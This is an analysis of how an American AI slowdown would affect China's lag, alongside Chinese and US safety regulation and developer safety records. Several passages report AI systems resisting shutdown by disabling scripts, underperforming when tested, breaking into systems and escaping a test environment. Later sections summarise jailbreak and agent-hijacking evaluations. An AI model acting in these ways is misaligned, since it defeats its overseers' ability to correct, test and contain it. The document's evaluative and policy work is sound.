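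| Lead | Half speed, s = 0 | Half speed, s = 0.5 | Full stop, s = 0 | Full stop, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months | 9 months | 18 months |

In this model, slowing down and stopping produce the same total delay. Over 28 months at half speed, American developers make 14 months of progress and end up 14 months behind where they would have been. A 14-month stop has the same result. Either way, the most delay the lead allows is the lead divided by (1 − s).

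Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American developers used up a whole seven-month lead, they could gain one year if s were about 0.4, but gaining two years would require s to be about 0.7.

The worry about China is serious only for large slowdowns, because much milder measures would hardly reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main American safety bills, plus the demands likely to come next, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If that made American developers 2% slower, a seven-month lead would last 29 years even with no spillover. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

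### How much of China's progress depends on America's?

The most useful published estimate is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. The paper puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. In the simple model, s is one-third if an eight-month lead takes a year to close, and two-thirds if a four-month lead takes a year.

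The estimate of a year is a judgement, though, and it constrains s only loosely. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch just by staying on their trend. So if the leader stopped just after releasing an unusually strong model, China could take about a year to catch up even with no spillover.

One rough historical test comes from an American acceleration rather than a slowdown. In September 2024, the frontier's pace on Epoch AI's index more than doubled. If Chinese developers had kept to the old pace, they would have fallen about 12 points further behind by spring 2026, but the gap grew by only about one point.

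Taken literally, that puts s at about 0.9, which is almost certainly too high. Much of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which anyone could pursue once the idea was public. Chinese developers were also gaining chips and experience. And an American slowdown may slow China less than American acceleration sped it up, because Chinese developers would still have the ideas that were already public.

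OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method for itself. The short interval shows that ideas can spread quickly from American to Chinese developers, but estimating s would also require knowing how long DeepSeek would have taken if o1 had never existed. If it would have needed only a few more months, it hardly depended on OpenAI, whereas a delay of several years would mean it depended on OpenAI a great deal.

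*America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, takes the case for high spillover furthest. It argues that if Chinese progress follows American progress, pacing American models might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The post admits that this is speculation and notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use. It proposes measuring the proportion of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. Until someone measures this, about one-half is a reasonable working value for s, but one-third and two-thirds are almost as plausible.

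The spillover would probably also change during a slowdown, because Chinese developers could keep distilling existing American models until they had nearly caught up. If so, the model's figures for s = 0.5 overestimate how long China would take to catch up, and the figures for s = 0 are more accurate.

### Chips, people and unreleased models

The calculation starts from the lead between public models, but American companies may have better ones they haven't released. With s = 0.5, two extra months of lead would let Western developers work at half speed for eight more months before the lead ran out. Any unreleased Chinese models would offset some of that extra time.

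If American companies held back new models but continued their research at full speed, the true lead would grow, by up to half a month every month if s = 0.5. But this wouldn't be a slowdown in the sense that matters for safety, because the more dangerous models would still exist inside the companies and safety researchers would have no extra time to prepare for them.

Chinese developers' own progress depends on their chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. If export controls halved the part of Chinese progress that doesn't depend on America, then with s = 0.5 and America at half speed, Chinese developers would also be at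 half speed, and the lead would stop shrinking. The controls would have to be tighter than they have been, because China's normal pace already reflects the existing chip shortage.

But the lead could run out sooner if a slowdown drove away people and money. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies' high pay and plentiful chips attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including many from China. If a slowdown made American research less attractive, some of them might leave or never come. If this made the independent part of Chinese progress 20% faster, then with s = 0.5 and Western developers at half speed, a seven-month lead would last 20 months instead of 28. A slowdown that limited research but let companies go on selling their existing models would drive away less money than one that also restricted sales.

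America's advantage in chips might let it slow down without losing ground. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American lead is in computing power and puts it at nine to one. Epoch AI's figures suggest a slightly smaller lead of seven to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

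Those two numbers imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. An American developer could therefore match its Chinese rival's pace with 29% of its own chips and use the rest for safety work or serving customers. With twice the rival's research compute, it would be about 1.4 times as fast. The argument weakens if China pools its chips in a single developer and American companies can't do the same. It also doesn't apply to a full stop, because extra chips can't maintain the lead if nobody uses them for research.

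Tighter controls on chips and distillation would help a slowdown less than they would help the lead. Suppose they produced the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. If China learned less from American models, it would also slow down less when America did. In the extreme case of no spillover, a 12-month lead would last 24 months at half speed, slightly less time than a seven-month lead would last with s = 0.5. A 24-month lead would last 48 months, so the controls clearly help at the upper end of that range.

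Theft could end the lead at any time. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from secure enough to keep out a determined state, so racing ahead might give China each new model soon after it exists. If American companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might have a larger lead later. Parrack makes the same argument, which is a good one if the companies actually do the security work, since a delay alone doesn't protect anything.

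### Does lost time stay lost?

The model assumes that the remaining lead stays the same once American developers return to normal speed. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contrasts this with the possibility that developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

If American developers have a seven-month lead and stop for six months with no spillover, they will be one month ahead when they resume. They will stay one month ahead if they only return to their old rate, but will regain the full seven-month lead if they make up all the lost ground. AI Impacts expects the outcome to be somewhere in between.

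How much of the lead a pause would use up depends on what happens during it. Afterwards, companies could put new data centres and ideas from smaller experiments straight into a bigger training run, but they would lack the lessons that come only from training and using large models. A strict ban on all capabilities research would therefore use up more of the lead than a ban on large training runs, but it would also produce a longer delay.

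Developers making up lost ground after a slowdown could compress years of progress into a short period, just when safety researchers most needed progress to be slow. Lifland and colleagues worry about this for long international agreements, which could leave a lot of computing power ready to use if the agreement collapsed. They worry less about an American slowdown because it would be short.

By one estimate, a domestic slowdown could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. The AI Futures Project's main scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. No plausible American lead is long enough to allow that delay, so the plan relies on an agreement with China.

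### When AI does the research

A few months' lead could become far more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Amodei says this speed-up has been happening since about the summer of 2026. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says there is good evidence of progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities.

In July, scaling01 estimated that AI models' time horizons in software engineering, the length of tasks they can handle, were doubling about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a seven-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks about 11 times as long, and if it fell to one month, 128 times as long.

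In one of Lifland and colleagues' examples, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating programming to outdoing top human experts at nearly every mental task. A seven-month lead is more than a third of that time. The follower might have an excellent automated programmer while the leader had something close to an automated version of every expert.

This is a reason to save the lead for later. Much more capable AI could help with safety research during time gained near the end. Lifland and colleagues criticise fixed limits on research computing because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. But they also see risks in waiting, because a government might change its mind or AI might pass the danger point before people agreed that it had.

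Automated research could also shorten the time a slowdown can last. If AI doubled the speed of Chinese developers' own research while American developers stood still, a seven-month lead would last three and a half months, assuming no spillover. Chinese developers could get that help from their own models or from open-weight ones, so American companies couldn't simply withhold it.

The level at which American developers stopped would then matter a great deal. If they stopped just short of AI that could run its own research, China would only have to match them and advance one more step for its own progress to start accelerating. American developers would have to restart before that happened, or losing the last few weeks of their lead could set them back more than losing all the earlier months.

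### When only one company slows down

All these figures assume that every leading American developer slows down. If only one does, the others soon take over the frontier, which limits the loss. For example, if the leading company is two months ahead of the next American one and stops for good, the national lead falls by at most two months, then holds for as long as the others keep their pace. If all American developers stop, the loss has no such limit.

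Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher.

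The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a pretraining run, the huge first stage of building a model, but didn't stop its research and development. Its researchers can still use existing models to test ideas and write code, and much of what they learn will go into the delayed model. Anthropic loses six weeks on that run, but only about a twentieth of that time, by this estimate, on the research that determines when dangerous capabilities arrive.

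A waiting period before companies use each new model for their own research would have more effect, because it would slow the research itself. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained while AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Each delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to every new model. Both are still far short of a year because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results all rely on one group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so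 they aren't independent evidence.

The simple model gives a rough upper limit on how much of the lead would be lost if every American company adopted the 60-day wait and no Chinese company did. The 126 days would use up about four months of the lead with no spillover, or two months with s = 0.5.

### What would have to be true for China to pass

Chinese developers would find it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. Once level, they would have no better American model to copy and would have to rely on their own progress. With s = 0.5, they would advance at half their normal speed, which is enough to pass American developers who had stopped but only enough to keep pace with ones working at half speed. Stealing a model can likewise bring China level but can't put it ahead.

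American developers could also start learning from Chinese ones. China could make this harder by keeping its best models closed, which would become more tempting once those models led the world.

Chinese developers would also need enough chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that China needs to concentrate enough computing power in at least one developer, but doesn't need to match America's national total. The report judges that China could match training runs on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as runs grow to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, though, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030.

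An American slowdown in training would make that requirement rise more slowly, which would help China catch up. To get clearly ahead, a Chinese developer would still have to do a larger training run than any before it, or find a better method that American developers had missed.

Lifland and colleagues point out that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would work only if someone noticed in time, which might be difficult because estimates of the lag often differ by several months and outsiders might not be able to test the most important Chinese models. A slowdown imposed by law could take further months to undo, unless the law already included conditions for ending it.

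A careful government would therefore end the slowdown well before the measured lead reached zero. If it kept three months of a seven-month lead as a margin for error, it could give up four. With s = 0.5, Western developers would lose those four months after 16 months at half speed or eight months of a full stop.

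## How seriously does Chinese government policy take AI safety?

China controls what AI products may say and show much more tightly than the United States does. Since 2024, Chinese officials have also warned that AI might escape human control. But China's main binding rules don't require developers to check, before releasing a new model, whether it could evade its operators or help someone build a biological weapon.

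Government policy matters for the third premise of the concession argument, that Chinese developers would be less careful than Western ones. If Chinese regulators take safety seriously, even a careless company may have to take precautions.

### Three meanings of one word

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. TC260, the national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, uses it in both senses on the title page of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The word is translated as "safety" in the English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

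In Chinese AI policy, "safety" covers at least three concerns. The oldest is content control, which means keeping AI from producing material that the Communist Party forbids. Another is ordinary product and data security, such as preventing leaks of personal data. The newest is catastrophic risk, which includes AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and AI that humans can no longer control.

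Chinese officials often mix concerns about serious misuse of AI with concerns about protecting the Party. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to ABC News, he warned of threats to China's political and ideological security, deepfakes that spread "political rumors", cyberattacks and data leaks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly. Chen named the hacking abilities of American models, which is a concern about serious misuse, but a good deal of what he said is about protecting the Party.

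The same mixture appeared in March 2026, when OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, became popular in China. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. A week later, Chen's ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely.

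### What a developer must do before release

The most important binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as any general chatbot can, the provider must assess the service's security and file the details with the CAC. In practice, the provider can't launch the service until the CAC has registered it.

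TC260 set out the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, unfair business practices and breaches of privacy. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions.

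These tests mainly check whether single answers are acceptable. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb could fail them for producing violent content. They don't measure whether a model could guide someone through months of work on a pathogen or copy itself to another computer. TC260 asked providers to pay attention to biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but it set no pass mark for any of them.

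The 2023 measures also exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering it. This is a large gap if the greatest danger comes from companies using their best models to speed up AI research.

Later binding rules have continued to focus mostly on content and product safety. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. In 2026, regulators banned AI companions for minors but dropped requirements that companies would have found hard to meet, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a clause on AI ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause gives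 developers no new binding duties.

China still has no national law devoted to AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised in early November 2026 to speed up work on comprehensive legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes plans for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards from development to deployment. These would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but officials have given no timetable.

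### How loss of control entered official documents

Most of what Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk is in non-binding documents. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI. It has kept its influence through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 updates every year.

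In the first version of its AI safety framework, from September 2024, TC260 said that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework. In the second version, a year later, TC260 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles for governing AI.

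Framework 2.0 sorts risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found growing concern about both loss of control and abuse of open-source models. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

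Two months before Framework 2.0, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It is a diplomatic document that creates no duties for companies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described the plan's safety proposals as detailed but China's implementation of them as unclear.

At the same conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". In May, the CAC and other agencies had issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The Straits Times notes that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, but in that setting the phrase can mean an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that resists its owner.

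TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is much more specific than earlier versions about how a model might get out of control. TC260 warns that a model may seize permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse its users' instructions. It cites reported cases in which a model disabled the script meant to shut it down, some models deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others broke into real systems to improve their scores.

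The preface of Framework 3.0 also warns that AI has started to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human control. Amodei made much the same observation when he argued for pacing. TC260 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk, but not for slower development.

### Which comes first, speed or safety?

Chinese officials usually say that development and safety support each other. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes before stepping on the accelerator. In this comparison, safety makes faster development possible. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also quotes his promise that China would not engage in "reckless international competition".

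When Chinese officials have to rank development and safety, they usually put development first. In Framework 3.0, a safety document, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also describes preventing risks as the starting point and ultimate aim of its work, but the priority on innovation gives regulators a reason to be lenient with companies. The framework recommends tolerance for new products and room to correct mistakes.

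The NDRC's priorities were clearer. In July 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He put faster innovation first and wider use of AI second, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). His third heading, on building up the industry, included the balance between development and safety and the promise of an AI law.

A lot of money supports those priorities. Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports a forecast from the same briefing that new investment in computing networks will reach 4 trillion yuan, or well over $500 billion, during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. The figure is for total investment and is not a government budget. China's AI computing capacity had also grown to 2.8 times its level a year earlier.

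Under the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the government wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. There is no comparable target for safety testing. But wide use of AI in factories and hospitals doesn't require the most powerful models.

### Is the concern about catastrophe genuine?

Concordia AI and Carnegie scholars think official concern about catastrophic risk has grown. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China began to speak more concretely about catastrophic risk even as it put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety. In September 2026, Concordia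 AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

The best argument for this reading is how specific the documents have become. A government interested only in censorship would not need to describe models that underperform on tests or disable their own shutdown scripts. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the goal had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap", as China Daily reported. The CAC probably would not have published the commentary if it considered the subject a distraction.

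Sceptics reply that the government's stated concern about AI safety has placed very little burden on Chinese developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that Chinese and foreign scientists should talk about catastrophic risks, but warns that the Party's political goals remain central and limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It also considers parts of the state's idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese government counts filters that hide criticism of it as safety measures, although they don't protect anyone from a dangerous model.

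Framework 3.0 gives the sceptics some support. Among its security risks, TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, so the document is also a complaint about American policy. Chinese safety policy has a diplomatic use too, because joining a body like the World AI Cooperation Organization can increase China's influence without making any Chinese model safer. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based organisation. Its main stated purpose is to help developing countries close the gap in AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

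The release of Framework 3.0 shortly before Xi's visit to Washington is weak evidence for the diplomatic explanation. The two earlier versions also came out in September, and TC260 published this one at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large state think tank, provides better evidence for the sceptics. In a November 2025 safety report, it accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. CAICT separately tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The ranking may be out of date, because it came before Xi's speech and most of the incidents that TC260 described. The test results are harder to dismiss, because a state institute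 found a dangerous weakness and no binding rule forced the developers to fix it.

CAICT launched another round of safety tests in 2026 and invited companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests could become a useful source of information, but a company with a worrying model can apparently choose not to take part.

Officials' concern may also depend on whose models misbehave. One of TC260's examples, a model breaking into outside systems, closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. As long as most cases involve American companies, Beijing can treat loss of control as an American failing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown may well change as its companies find evidence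 of catastrophic risk in their own models. Some such evidence had already appeared by then, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment in August.

### What regulators punish

Enforcement is a good test of these readings, because a government has something to lose by punishing companies it also wants to succeed. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, and names the labelling rules as one of the main causes. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for breaking those rules. Both products belong to ByteDance, so the regulator was willing to penalise one of China's biggest technology companies.

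Labels help people recognise deepfakes, but they have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. The penalties therefore support the sceptics' view of China's present priorities. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believe, because the CAC can't easily punish a company for skipping a test that no law requires. The penalties also show that a rule on catastrophic risk would probably be enforced to some extent if Beijing wrote one.

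### Open weights as a harder test

Policy on open-weight models reveals more about how seriously Beijing takes safety, because safety conflicts with something else Beijing wants. TC260 acknowledges that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy after release. (It also criticizes closed models, mainly because outsiders can't inspect their safeguards.) If Beijing made preventing catastrophic misuse its priority, it would have good reason to restrict the release of the most capable weights.

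The Chinese government had not stopped developers from releasing open-weight models by the summer of 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in the same month that Xi called for human control over AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that, besides their commercial advantages, open models win China goodwill and compete with expensive American products. Analysts from the consultancy Trivium told the Sinica Podcast that the state was weighing the models' competitiveness against cybersecurity risks and the need to keep models controllable.

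In July, policy analysts thought new regulation might be imminent, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", under which more dangerous models would presumably face stricter rules. Such a system could let most models stay open while holding back a few.

Officials had also been discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which suggests that protecting Chinese technology was at least as important as preventing misuse. Whatever the motive, keeping weights in China would make them harder for foreign terrorists to get, but it would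 not reduce the risk of a Chinese company losing control of its own model.

China had new AI export controls by late October, but Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. So China has so far accepted the risks of open models in return for their benefits. US law doesn't ban open models either. American companies choose to keep their best models closed, and California's frontier law doesn't forbid publishing weights.

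### Which country has the stricter rules?

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator that could evaluate and block dangerous models, but none has passed. The Trump administration puts speed ahead of caution, and Leicht notes that the president has shown no interest in a coordinated slowdown.

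The binding U.S. rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million, as Mills reports. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control, neither of which China's registration tests cover.

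New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect on the same day. It will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

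| Issue | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before a public chatbot launches | Required, mainly to control content and data | Not required |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Required nationally | No national requirement |
| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Not required | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Reports of serious AI incidents | Only under general cybersecurity rules | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
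| Outside safety audits | Optional | Required in Illinois from 2028 |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt from registration | California requires reports on catastrophic risk |
| Government power to block a release | The CAC can withhold registration | Proposed in Congress |

China is stricter about ordinary products and gives its government more power over them, but American states are stricter about catastrophic risk, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about a careless leader. The law therefore gives the third premise some support, but less than people often assume. The stricter American rules are recent and mostly require companies to write down and disclose what they do. A company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that New York's law covers.

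American disclosure rules let outsiders read and criticise companies' plans, an advantage that China's private registration process lacks. Whistleblower protection also supports outside scrutiny, because a company's staff are often the first to know about a dangerous model. Chinese researchers would have much less freedom to expose a failure publicly.

China could tighten its rules faster than the United States, though. The CAC already reviews chatbots before launch, and TC260 has a list of dangerous behaviours. Adding tests for those behaviours to the registration process might need only a new standard, while Congress would have to create a regulator first. The tests would still miss models that a company keeps for its own researchers, unless Beijing also removed the exemption for internal use. California's law does cover internal use, and large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic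 risks they find there to the state. But the state can't order a company to stop using a model because of a summary.

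## Are Chinese developers less careful than American ones?

Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, leading Chinese developers publish less about safety, report fewer tests for dangerous abilities and protect their models less well against misuse. But they aren't clearly worse than every American company. Alibaba and Z.ai get better marks for safety than xAI, the developer of Grok.

### Grades for nine companies

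The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The table shows the overall scores and four of the areas. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks and known incidents, and "existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

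| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
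| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average about 1.8 points and the Chinese ones about 0.7. But the difference between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice the difference between those averages, so nationality is a poor guide to a company's score. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 came closest to the American frontier that summer.

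**Safety frameworks.** A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies have published one, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not. But the American frameworks aren't very binding. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework doesn't specify who makes the decisions.

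The three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment because the experts found little or nothing to assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document the tests they run before release. Some of these tests use versions of their models trained not to refuse requests, to show what someone could do with a model after getting past its safeguards. But none of the three had run a human uplift trial on the models graded. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, when the model helps them.

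Outside evaluation is weak in both countries. Some American companies pay their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after broad use inside the company. In China, CAICT's tests are voluntary, though it planned to publish the 2026 results, according to ChinAI. Open weights help because they let foreign institutes test a Chinese model without its developer's permission.

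There is no good comparison of how well companies protect their model weights from theft. The institute didn't grade this because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft, but it still needs to protect its unreleased models.

The grades partly measure openness about safety, and the institute says it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't. Chinese developers also run unpublished tests for their regulator. Those tests mostly concern content, so they probably include little work on catastrophic risk, but they may help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than Meta and xAI.

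### What the models agree to do

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. In 2026 the safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

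GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. But it never refused on ten tasks to build working attacks on known software flaws with no stated malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore often get help by leaving out the reason for the request. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

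These tests may make Z.ai look less careful than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters Z.ai may use on its paid service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. The comparison is still a fair measure of what an attacker can get.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations, though it was less capable at hacking than the best American models.

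DeepSeek had the worst results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

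The announcement of these results quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was hardly neutral. But its later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was more favourable. The model resisted all the public hijacking attacks, and it resisted tailored attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than the American closed ones. A 2025 result for DeepSeek is therefore a poor guide to Z.ai's models in 2026.

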